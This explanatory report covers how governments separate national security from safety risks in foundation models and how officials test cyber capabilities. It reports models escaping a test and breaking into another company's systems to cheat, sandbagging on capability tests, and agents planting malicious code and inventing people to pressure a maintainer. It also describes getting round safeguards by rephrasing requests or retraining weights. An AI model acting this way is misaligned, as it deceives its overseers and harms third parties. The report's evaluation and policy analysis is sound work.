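# National security risks from foundation models: how governments assess them and how they differ from safety risks

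## What makes a risk from an AI model a matter of national security?

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data so that people can adapt it to many tasks. Chatbots, coding assistants and AI agents (programs that plan and take actions on a computer with little supervision) all run on foundation models. Governments now test the most capable of these models, usually called frontier models, for harm that an attacker, a hostile state or the model itself could do to a country. They treat some of the dangers they find as matters of national security and others as matters of safety.

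Calling an AI risk a matter of national security affects which responses seem justified. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, a study of 25 statements by US agencies, technical bodies and media outlets, found talk of both threats and risks. Talk of threats names concrete adversaries and makes extraordinary measures look legitimate, while talk of risks leads towards prevention through ordinary regulation. In *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, accepts that frontier AI deserves some attention from security officials, but worries that a small group increasingly decides who may use these models, on terms that outsiders cannot see.

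### One model, many users

A foundation model is built on a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of varying strength. The model's weights are the numbers that record those strengths. During training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that drew on more than 100 experts. Training produces, in practice, a file of weights, and anyone who has the file can run and alter the model. Some developers keep the file private and let customers send requests over the internet. Others publish it, which makes the model "open-weight", and after that nobody can recall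 it.

A foundation model learns general abilities from its training data, and the same ability can serve a hospital or an attacker. A hospital's technicians might ask a model to find a flaw in their patient-record software so they can repair it, and an extortionist might ask for the same flaw to break in. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about weaknesses in national plans for biological emergencies. The answer could help a health official or someone planning an attack, and both may word the request the same way.

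Developers respond with safeguards, which are measures that are supposed to stop a model from helping with harm. They remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, run separate programs that block suspicious inputs and outputs, and watch accounts for signs of misuse (the deliberate use of a model to cause harm). These measures are imperfect. Bengio and colleagues report that users can sometimes get a forbidden answer by rephrasing the request or breaking it into innocent-looking steps. Anyone with the weights of an open-weight model can also retrain it to undo much of its refusal training.

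### Three tests that do not always agree

A safety risk is the chance that a model causes harm through error, misbehaviour or ordinary use, whether or not anyone intends it. A national security risk is the chance of harm serious enough to threaten a state, its defences, its critical services or large numbers of its people, usually with an adversary involved. These definitions overlap, and the terms are used inconsistently. In the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report*, "safety" covers malicious misuse as well as malfunction, and "security" means only that an AI system can withstand technical interference such as hacking or theft. "AI security" may therefore refer to protecting a model from attack, while "national security" often refers to protecting people from harm a model could cause. *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), from the US advocacy group Center for AI Policy,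 points out that Chinese has one word, *ānquán*, for both safety and security.

People who want a firmer line between safety and security mostly draw it by whether there is an adversary. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) reserves "safety" for unintended harm and "security" for deliberate attack, and illustrates the difference with a message sent over a bad line. If random noise is the only problem, the sender can attach a checksum, a short number calculated from the text, which the receiver recalculates to catch errors. But a person who tampers with the message can calculate a new checksum to match, so the sender then needs cryptography and a secret key. Unlike noise, an opponent adapts to the defence, so a good record against accidents is weak evidence that a system will withstand attacks.

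*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, also sorts risks by who, if anyone, has bad intent, but it allows the AI system to be the adversary. Its categories are misuse, where the user is the adversary; misalignment, where the AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intent; mistakes, where the system does not know it is causing harm; and structural risks, where the harm comes from many parties interacting and no single one is at fault. An AI agent that burns out a power line because it did not know the line needed maintenance counts as a mistake, even if the damage causes a citywide blackout.

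That blackout shows why other people judge by the size of the harm instead. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, prioritises risks that could cause "severe and widespread harm or pose threats to national security". The "or" implies that a harm can be severe and widespread without threatening national security. Neither half of the phrase includes a number, so applying the size test takes a good deal of judgement.

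Another test is who or what is harmed. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, said in 2025 that the institute deals with dangers to the British people, their way of life, and the "sovereignty and stability" that support it. Fraud with a cloned voice has a clear perpetrator and can ruin its victim, but it does not destabilize the state. The UK government press release that gave the institute its present name, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, accordingly lists "national security and crime" as two things.

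Four cases show how far the tests can come apart.

| Case | Is there an adversary? | Is the harm large? | Is the state the victim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives wrong medical advice | No | Small per patient, perhaps large in total | No |
| A terrorist uses a model to prepare an attack | Yes, the user | Yes, if the attack works | Yes, along with the people attacked |
| A model from a rival state has a hidden flaw | Only if someone planted it | Unknown until the flaw takes effect | Depends on who runs the model |
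| An agent breaks out of a test | No human one | Depends on what it reaches | In the best-known case, companies |

Wrong medical advice is a standard example of a safety failure, and Lin and colleagues use it. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. At least 700 million people a week were using leading AI systems by the time of their review, so the total harm from wrong medical advice could conceivably exceed that of a terrorist attack. Hardly anyone would call such advice a national security matter, though, which suggests that the amount of harm alone doesn't determine what counts as one. A terrorist attack is easy to classify because it meets all three tests.

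With the rival state's model, the adversary test depends on something that testers may be unable to observe. The same weakness is an ordinary bug if a tired engineer left it in and an act of sabotage if an intelligence service asked for it. American officials do not wait for proof of intent. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) looks for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems, according to its web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. (NIST is the US standards agency that houses the centre. The odd title follows from the federal government's decision to write "super intelligence" for artificial intelligence, which Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, describes.)

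On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped from an isolated cybersecurity test and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a paper from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, recounts that the models were looking for information that would help them cheat on the test. No human had ordered a break-in, and no state was the target. Under Lin and colleagues' version of the adversary test, the episode starts as a safety failure, but under the version Shah and colleagues use, the model itself may count as the adversary.

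### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Capability is what a model can do when someone tries hard to draw it out, while propensity is what the model tends to do in use. The two vary separately. CSIS gives the example of a model that obediently helps a criminal, which is dangerous but not misaligned, and of one that breaks rules while trying to help, which may be misaligned without being dangerous.

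A security assessor mostly wants the capability, measured with the safeguards off. Shah and colleagues set out the logic. If a model without safeguards cannot do the harmful task, nobody needs to argue about how good the safeguards are. If it can, the developer adds protections, and a separate team then tries to defeat them. That team gets unfair advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences, because a real attacker may put in far more effort than the testers can. There is also the possibility that the safeguards will simply not be there, because the developer published the weights or a thief took them. (Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025.)

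A safety assessor also needs to know how often things go wrong with ordinary users, which has to be measured with the safeguards on. The 19% figure for medical questions is one such rate. These rates can badly mislead a security assessor, because an attacker can try many times. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request 999 times in 1,000 and gives real help once. An attacker who automates 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.999^1000), and with 5,000 attempts the chance passes 99%. The attacker still has to recognise the good answer among the refusals and the nonsense, which a novice may fail to do.

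Testers can't fully separate a model's capability from its propensity. In some experiments, models scored worse than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions on their use. When this happens, the score depends partly on the model's propensity to show what it can do, so a low score is weaker evidence that the model lacks a dangerous capability. Propensity also matters directly when the concern is what the model itself might do. Bengio and colleagues argue that for people to lose control of an AI system, the system needs enough capability to undermine oversight, a propensity to use that capability harmfully, and a setting that gives it the access to do so.

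### Misuse, malfunction and systemic risk

The *International AI Safety Report* sorts risks into three groups and warns that they overlap. Misuse covers criminal content such as scams and sexual deepfakes, attempts to manipulate opinion, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions cover unreliable behaviour and loss of control, meaning AI systems that act outside human direction in a way people cannot readily stop or correct. Systemic risks come from widespread use across society; the report discusses the effects on jobs and on people's ability to think and choose for themselves. (European Union law uses "systemic risk" differently, for risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models.)

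Governments usually count only misuse risks as national security risks, and only some of those. The U.S. Department of Commerce has CAISI focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". CAISI considers manipulation separately, when it examines foreign influence that might come with an adversary's models. UK AISI also works on cyber and chemical-biological risks, but it adds criminal misuse and autonomous systems, so it covers some malfunction risks too. Governments usually don't count unreliable answers, lost jobs or weakened critical thinking as national security risks.

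The Center for AI Policy thinks it is a mistake to look only at misuse, and compares it to worrying about who is flying an aeroplane while ignoring whether the aeroplane works. A model that malfunctions while running a water system, an electricity grid or a battlefield system could do devastating damage with no enemy involved. This criticism overstates the British institute's focus on misuse, since the institute also studies autonomous systems. But it is a valid objection to the adversary test, because a failed grid harms the state whether or not anybody meant it to fail.

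### Uplift and marginal risk

Even with a clear adversary, a model that can recite something dangerous has not necessarily made anyone more dangerous. Assessors therefore try to measure uplift, which is how much better an attacker does with the model than without it. For a given attacker and a given task, it is a difference between two probabilities:

Uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success without the model)

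An attacker without the model still has everything else, typically including an internet connection. In an uplift study, researchers give one group of people access to a model and a comparison group only the ordinary tools, then measure how both groups perform.

Whether a risk from an AI model is a matter of national security depends heavily on who the attacker is. CSIS describes a ladder leading up to a gate, the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. A novice starts near the bottom of the ladder, while a state laboratory starts near the top. AI can provide computer code or advice on a failed experiment, but it cannot supply enriched uranium. The same model may therefore help a novice a great deal without making the harm feasible, yet make it feasible for a laboratory by providing the one thing it lacked.

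Published results are also easy to misread because they often come as ratios. In one study that CSIS cites, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. The size of the uplift depends on how many people in the internet group succeeded. To take two invented rates, if 1% had succeeded, the rate with the model would be about 4.5%, an uplift of 3.5 percentage points. If 10% had succeeded, it would be about 34%, an uplift of 24 points. The study also measured only the writing of a protocol. In a trial of models from mid-2025, 153 people did the laboratory work itself, and AI had no significant effect on whether they completed the multistage task.

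Marginal risk applies the same subtraction to a decision about a model. It is the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools and information already allow:

Marginal risk = P(harm if the model is available) − P(harm if it is not)

Here the probability covers everyone who might try, and the world without the new model still includes other companies' models. A new model could give novices large uplift compared with the internet alone and still add little marginal risk if they can already run an equally capable open-weight model on their laptops.

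Marginal risk is a sensible measure for one release but a misleading one for a long series, because each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next. Bengio and colleagues warn that small additions can compound into a substantial total. Suppose the yearly chance of some catastrophe starts at 1% and ten successive releases each add half a percentage point. Every developer can truthfully report a marginal risk of 0.5 points, even though the yearly chance has risen to 6%.

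## How have governments drawn the line between security and safety?

Before officials can use uplift or marginal risk to measure a harm, someone has to decide which harms to measure. Governments have written those decisions into executive orders, ministerial statements, a European regulation and the plans for their testing institutes. Nearly all of these documents include cyberattacks and biological weapons. Governments disagree about whether to include models that evade human control, manipulation, and everyday harms such as discrimination.

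### The American order of 2023

President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, on October 30, 2023. It defines a "dual-use foundation model" as one that is trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning to predict parts of the data from other parts), has at least tens of billions of parameters, and can be used in a wide range of contexts. The model must also perform well, or be easy to modify so that it does, at tasks that could seriously endanger the country's security, its economy, or the health and safety of its people.

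The order gives three examples of these tasks. The first is making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The second is powerful cyber operations that automatically find and exploit weaknesses in a wide range of targets. The third is evading human control or oversight "through means of deception or obfuscation".

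A model that deceives its overseers may have no human attacker behind it, in which case it is a safety problem under the strict adversary test of Lin and colleagues. Biden's executive order lists such deception alongside nerve gas and malware, apparently because its drafters classified dangers by the harm they could do to the country. The list is open-ended, since "such as" precedes the examples.

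The definition is about capability as security assessors use the word, so a model meets it even if the developer adds safeguards meant to stop users from reaching the dangerous abilities. The size requirement fits less well with this focus on capability, because a small model trained only on genetic sequences could help with a pathogen and still fall outside the definition. NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, used "foundation model" and "dual-use foundation model" as synonyms in a report on models with public weights, but acknowledged that others apply the shorter term to models of any size and that not all foundation models have dual-use abilities.

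This category was a narrow part of a very broad order. In the opening paragraph, Biden listed national security risks in the same sentence as fraud, discrimination, disinformation and lost jobs, and later passages deal with workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy. The order's definition of red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail) covers both discriminatory outputs and misuse. The order also called for a memorandum on national security, which the White House issued as *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Its recipients included the directors of the National Security Agency and the pandemic preparedness office, and its full title includes the words "safety, security, and trustworthiness".

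President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some tasks in Trump's 2026 Executive Order 14409 resemble tasks in Biden's. But the newer order classes a model as a "covered frontier model" based on its cyber abilities alone.

### Britain changes the name and keeps most of the work

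Peter Kyle, the UK technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on February 14, 2025, at the Munich Security Conference. The government said the institute would work with the defence ministry's science laboratory and set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office (the interior ministry). That team would study subjects including AI-made images of child sexual abuse, which is a grave crime but hardly a threat to the state. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". But Kyle also said its work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

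If Kyle and Hogarth were right, the institute gave up very little. Kyle made this case ten days later in a written statement, the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), saying the new name better reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". He wrote that his department dealt with bias elsewhere. It was supporting work on discrimination through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, and its work on AI assurance was meant to help the economy adopt AI safely and responsibly. Kyle did not describe either programme as testing frontier models, so the government body with the closest access to a leading chatbot may not be the one checking whether it treats ethnic groups differently.

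Kyle still included one danger that doesn't involve an attacker. Citing the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, he said that risks could come "from the models themselves" and promised that the institute would be critical to dealing with them.

Outsiders disagree about what the UK institute's new name means. Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that works on the social effects of data and AI, said in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* that the government appeared to be "pivoting away from 'safety' towards 'national security'". The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) describes the name as reflecting a broader mandate that covers both safety and security.

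The institute's later work fits the broader description better. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, AI agents that the institute was testing took unauthorised actions on the live internet. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The episode embarrassed the institute, which had deliberately given the agent internet access and had not actively monitored it. It also shows that staff were still studying what models do without human direction. Institute researchers had also helped to run experiments on nearly 77,000 people in Britain to find out what makes chatbots politically persuasive, and published the results five months after the renaming. This research comes close to questions of free speech, although the researchers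 were measuring influence and had no say over what anyone may publish.

By 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute belonged to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. The UK government's *AI Security Institute* page gives the institute's mission as equipping governments with "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", a phrase that includes neither "safety" nor "security".

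### America takes out the word "safety"

The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on June 3, 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name. Lutnick kept national security as a standard for AI while objecting to what he saw as officials' misuse of the term. He complained that "censorship and regulations" had long been used "under the guise of national security", and in the same paragraph promised that commercial AI would stay secure by the country's national security standards.

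The first tasks on CAISI's list are technical. The centre develops guidelines for measuring the security of AI systems and makes voluntary agreements with developers, under which it leads unclassified tests. The tests focus on "demonstrable" risks, such as cyber, biological and chemical dangers. Other tasks concern international competition. The centre compares American systems with those of adversaries, tracks the adoption of foreign AI, and represents the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

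The department's list omits bias and loss of control. Biden's definition had named evasion of human control, so omitting it in 2025 changed the emphasis. But the department did not rule it out, since the examples again follow the words "such as", and it did not define "demonstrable". If the word means that testers can show the danger in an experiment, it excludes less now than it did in 2025. By July 2026, OpenAI's models had broken out of a test and into another company's systems, which clearly demonstrated the risk of losing control.

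CAISI's publications closely follow the competitive part of the list. In September 2025 it published an evaluation that compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American models on performance, cost and resistance to attack. It also measured how often the models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's positions. CAISI therefore treats the political content of a chatbot's answers as a security matter when the chatbot comes from an adversary, even though Lutnick had seemed to want officials to leave such content alone.

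*Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics* (Carvao, 2025) describes the American change as a shift in the vision of governance, from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (MacKenzie), published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes the institute's core mission as continuing under a new name. Each account fits part of the institute's task list. Testing for weapons and cyber abilities continued after the change of president, but the duty to resist foreign regulation has little to do with testing.

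### Europe treats weapons risks as product risks

The European Union's 2024 AI Act regulates AI mainly as something that companies sell or use in the EU's single market. It puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models (roughly, foundation models) that carry "systemic risk". This is a risk that is specific to the models' high-impact capabilities and can spread at scale along the value chain, from the companies that build products on a model to the customers who use them. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could foreseeably damage public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

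A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives developers a way to show that they meet these duties. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to providers of models with systemic risk, but not to AI systems, the finished products that companies build around a model. According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, developers must always assess four risks: CBRN threats, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The first three match the examples in Biden's revoked order almost exactly.

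Developers must also look for risks beyond the four specified, from major accidents to harm to democratic processes, according to *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) by ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that campaigns for responsible AI. They do this for each major decision, such as releasing a model or starting a large training run. A developer estimates how likely and how severe each risk is and decides whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer adds protections and assesses the model again. The code is therefore much broader than CAISI's task list, and it requires the company to do the assessment.

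The EU AI Act covers biological weapons but excludes national security. Under Article 2(3), the Act does not affect "the competences of the Member States concerning national security", whatever kind of body a country uses for the work (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, a law firm's online copy of the 2024 wording). The Act also does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*, a copy of one of the law's introductory paragraphs, gives the drafters' reasons. They relied on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state, and they considered international law the better framework for the use of force.

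The systemic risk rules are compatible with the exclusion because the rules concern what a model on the market could do, while the exclusion depends on what an AI system is used for. Suppose a company sells a chatbot across Europe, and tests show that the model behind it could help a novice grow a dangerous virus. The EU can make the company reduce that risk because the company is selling to the public, much as it can make a manufacturer fix a dangerous boiler. But if Germany's intelligence service commissions its own system to search for people who are trying to grow the virus, the Act does not apply to that system. Germany also decides how closely to watch suspects and how much vaccine to store.

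The EU AI Act's wording helps to separate the risks it covers from the matters it excludes. Its definition of systemic risk mentions "public security", which EU law allows market rules to protect, while its exclusion mentions "national security". But an attack with a virus would damage both.

The exclusion does not cover every measure a government takes for national security. Vogiatzoglou explains in *The AI Act National Security Exception* that EU judges distinguish between what a state does itself and what it makes companies do. If a government imposes duties on private firms in a field that EU law touches, EU rules apply even when the aim is national security, and the EU's Court of Justice can review the measure. A member state that ordered a developer to hand over a model's weights for security reasons could therefore probably expect a court challenge.

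Some dangers may still be covered by neither the EU nor its member states. The EU amended Article 2 in 2026 (*Article 2*, annotated legal text), but Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, still describe national security as the responsibility of each member state. They point out that the definition of systemic risk refers to the Union market and harms that spread at scale, rather than to the exposure of any one country. For example, a model unusually good at attacking software used only by Estonia's power grid might be a serious concern for Estonia but have little effect on the EU market. Estonia would have to identify that danger itself, and the Act does not provide it with a laboratory to do so.

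### Germany gives safety and security to different agencies

Germany's National Security Council decided on June 8, 2026, to build such a laboratory. Chancellor Friedrich Merz chairs the council, which includes ministers and representatives of the security agencies. Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reported that the council also wanted to review the country's laws on emergency supplies and preparedness. This setting suggests that ministers saw AI as a national security threat, as they would a blackout or a war.

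One recent reason for Germany's plan to set up a national AI safety institute was Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic had delayed its release after warning that the model could find vulnerabilities in operating systems, and the German government did not at first get access to it, according to Newswav's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute*. *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026), a position paper from Germany's digital industry association, Bitkom, cited Mythos as proof that AI directly affects German security. It complained that the government did not know in enough detail what frontier models can do.

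The institute started as a "virtual" body that draws on two existing agencies. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), the cybersecurity regulator, covers security, and the Federal Network Agency (BNetzA), which coordinates national enforcement of the AI Act, covers safety. In Newswav's report, "AI security" means protection against cyberattacks, and "AI safety" means ensuring that models do not become dangerous for humanity. Under this division, a model that escapes control is a safety matter, though the security council set up the institute that will study it. Biological weapons do not clearly fit either category.

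Pralle and colleagues call the scope of the mandate the most consequential open question. The council's decision seems to refer mainly to cyber risks. invest-in.berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026), the city's account of the opening, also cites growing attention to loss of control. The digital ministry has promised a second phase covering a wider range of subjects, including the opportunities that AI brings, but it has not said exactly what the limits are. Pralle and colleagues want the institute to look beyond the EU's category of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Their example is genome language models that could help someone design a pathogen, the same kind of model that Biden's definition could miss.

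Wählisch describes a wider disagreement among Germans about what the institute is for. Bitkom wants it to cover only the threats that frontier models pose to national security and technological sovereignty. Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence want it to also examine privacy, ethics, human oversight, and the use of AI in employment, healthcare and policing.

### Languages with one word for both

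German officials borrow English words to make this distinction because the German *Sicherheit* means both safety and security. Die Zeit simply calls the new body a *Sicherheitsinstitut*. The Center for AI Policy pointed out that the Chinese word *ānquán* is similarly broad, but Chinese officials have made less effort to separate its two meanings.

In September 2024, China's national cybersecurity standards committee published a framework officially titled *AI Safety Governance Framework* in English. "AI Security Governance Framework" would be an equally good translation, because the Chinese word *ānquán* means both safety and security. The framework's list of *ānquán* risks includes biased and unreliable outputs, cyberattacks, misuse of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that people can no longer control. It also includes content that threatens "ideological security",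 so Chinese officials count political speech among the risks they want to manage, while Britain's AI Security Institute says it does not focus on that subject.

Vocabulary alone does not explain all this. German also has one word for safety and security, yet Germany gave the two jobs to different agencies. But the broad word does make translations unreliable. An English reader who sees a Chinese official promise "AI safety" cannot tell from the phrase whether the official means protection from faulty products, foreign hackers or unwelcome opinions.

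### What does a narrow remit buy?

A government might prefer a narrow security institute because it hopes to attract better experts, get access to secrets and keep politicians' support. But a broader institute could also pay experts well if it had the money and the right employment rules, which weakens the argument about experts. Pralle and colleagues report that the British institute has £66 million a year, priority access to computing power, and better salaries than the rest of the civil service. Germany ordinarily forbids bodies that depend on federal money to pay their staff more than comparable federal employees. It has already made an exception for SPRIND, a state-owned company outside the security field that funds risky inventions, because SPRIND competes with private firms for people. A narrow remit does at least stop a fixed budget from being spread over too many subjects.

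The need for access to secrets is a better argument for a focus on security, at least when the secrets are the state's own. A tester who doesn't know which attack methods worry the intelligence services may test for the wrong ones. The British institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre and the wider national security community, which probably wouldn't share much with an office that mostly studied hiring software.

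Developers decide whether to show an unreleased model to a government institute, and Pralle and colleagues argue that developers need to know whether they are dealing with a scientific partner or a future regulator. A developer might fear that the BNetzA would use what it learned through the German institute to ask the European Commission to act against the company. Pralle and colleagues propose sharing only general findings with regulators and withholding confidential details about particular developers. This argument for separating research from enforcement would apply equally to an institute with a broad research programme. A security remit does not guarantee access either, since they also cite reporting that the British institute may struggle to see models before release.

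The argument about political support has the best evidence, though it comes mostly from the United States. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, but a government office for testing frontier models survived and still covers cyber and biological risks. MacKenzie credits support from lawmakers of both parties, industry groups and the public. An institute known mainly for studying discrimination probably would not have lasted. But the office also took on the job of promoting American technology abroad, and Wählisch treats the episode as a warning of how easily a new administration can redirect an institute.

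The AI Now Institute, an American research group that is often critical of the AI industry, criticised the British change over the use of AI in defence rather than the neglect of bias. In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, Khlaaf argued that frontier models are themselves a security weakness when defence agencies use them, because they have cyber vulnerabilities and adversaries can extract sensitive training data. She welcomed the possibility that the British institute would investigate this, but feared that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" would lead to such systems being declared secure too early. She wanted the government to insulate evaluators from industry partnerships.

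Her worry about industry has some basis. On the day of the renaming, the UK government also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore AI in public services, and Anthropic's chief executive promised in the same press release to keep working closely with the institute, which tests the company's models. A different government unit had made the agreement, but that unit and the institute answered to the same minister. Wählisch adds that an institute that criticises a company too forcefully may lose the company's cooperation, while companies can mention government testing in their own reports without disclosing what the testers found.

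Khlaaf's prediction about defence has less evidence behind it so far. She made her statement when the institute was renamed, so she could not cite an unsafe military system that it had approved, and Wählisch doesn't report one either. The institute also disclosed its own failure in July 2026, which an organisation that only wanted to reassure people would not do. But it is easier for an institute to be frank about its own mistakes than about those of a company whose next model it hopes to see. Khlaaf's remedy also creates a problem with access, because an evaluator with no ties to companies may have very little to evaluate as long as they share their models voluntarily. A government that wanted both independence and access would probably have to make access compulsory, which means giving up the non-regulatory status that Pralle and colleagues recommend.

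| Jurisdiction | Term used | Risks included | Risks left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, October 2023 to January 2025 | Dual-use foundation model | CBRN weapons, cyber operations, evasion of human control | Small or specialised models; bias, fraud and job losses, which other parts of the order covered |
| United States, since June 2025 | Demonstrable risks | Cyber, biological and chemical risks; backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' models | No mention of bias or loss of control |
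| United Kingdom, since February 2025 | Serious AI risks with security implications | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, child sexual abuse, risks from the models themselves | Bias and freedom of speech |
| European Union | Systemic risk | CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and other large-scale harm to health, safety, public security, rights or society | Systems solely for military, defence or national security use; possibly threats to a single country |
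| Germany, since June 2026 | "Security" and "safety", in English | Cyber risks first, then loss of control | Not yet settled |
| China | *Ānquán* | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, bias, unreliable outputs, political content | No clear exclusions |

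## How do officials test whether a model could carry out a cyberattack?

Cyberattacks are easier to test than most other dangers that governments assess. Testers can build a computer network that nobody depends on, tell a model to break into it, and see how far it gets. UK AISI has tracked models' cyber abilities since 2023. It started by questioning chatbots, moved on to hacking puzzles, and now lets AI agents attack whole simulated networks.

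### Setting up the attack

Testers first decide whose attack to imitate. An amateur who asks a chatbot for advice calls for a different test from an agent that works alone, and UK AISI's network tests imitate the agent. In the latest one, the institute did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, as Zorz (2026) points out in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. The results therefore do not strictly measure uplift, which is the increase in an attacker's chance of success. They may come close for a novice who could never break into the network unaided, because that person's baseline is about zero, but the novice would still have to get hold of the model without its safeguards and connect it to the victim's network. A professional team might have got in anyway, so an agent would mainly save it time and money, which uplift does not capture.

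The choice of target matters as much. If a model breaks into a badly protected network, officials learn something about the threat it poses to small firms with poor security, but very little about the threat to a central bank.

Next, the testers need a version of the model with reduced safeguards, which in practice they have to request from the developer. Testers therefore learn little about what an ordinary customer could do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports, for example, that the public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of a set of requests written to get around the safeguards, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker can try many times, but getting one request through is far from enough for an attack, because breaking into a network requires the model to comply continuously for hours, and OpenAI has also extended its monitoring of high-risk users.

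The model also needs tools. Testers connect it to a computer loaded with standard security software through a "scaffold", a program that lets the model run commands and read the results. They also limit how many tokens, or fragments of text, the model can read and write. In its network tests of April 2026, UK AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt, and the best model was still improving when it reached the limit. A failure may therefore only mean that the model ran out of tokens. Zorz reports that better scaffolds, higher token limits or a human helper could raise the scores, so officials should treat a failure as specific to the set-up tested and a success as the minimum the model can do.

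### Single tasks

The cheapest tests are "capture the flag" challenges, which security professionals also use for training and competitions. The tester hides a piece of text, the flag, in a system with a security flaw, and the model has to exploit the flaw to retrieve the text. Scoring is easy because the model either returns the right text or doesn't. UK AISI sorts its challenges into levels from technical non-expert to expert. No model could complete an expert challenge before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at expert challenges 73% of the time, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

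Tests made up of single tasks quickly become too easy. *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, says Mythos was the first model to finish every task in CyBench, a public set of challenges. Once a model gets everything right, the test can't distinguish it from a better one, so testers have to write harder tasks. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI on 226 challenges that use real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol.

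The percentage of challenges a model solves depends on how hard they are, so UK AISI also compares models with people. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then calculates the model's "time horizon", the task length beyond which its success rate falls below a chosen level, such as 80%. In November 2025 the institute estimated that cyber time horizons were doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised that figure to 4.7 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend too.

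Time horizons are useful for tracking trends but poor at predicting whether a model will complete a particular task. The AI Security Institute acknowledges that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, while easily completing others that people find hard. The February estimate also used a limit of 2.5 million tokens, one fortieth of what the institute allowed in its network tests, so it probably understated what a well-funded attacker could get from a model.

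### The first simulated networks

Real attacks require many steps in a row, so a model that usually succeeds at each step can still fail to complete the attack. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time. If one mistake ended the attack, the model would finish only about 19% of the time (0.95^32). Agents can often go back and retry, so this calculation underestimates their success rate, but it shows why scores on single tasks are not enough to predict success in a whole attack.

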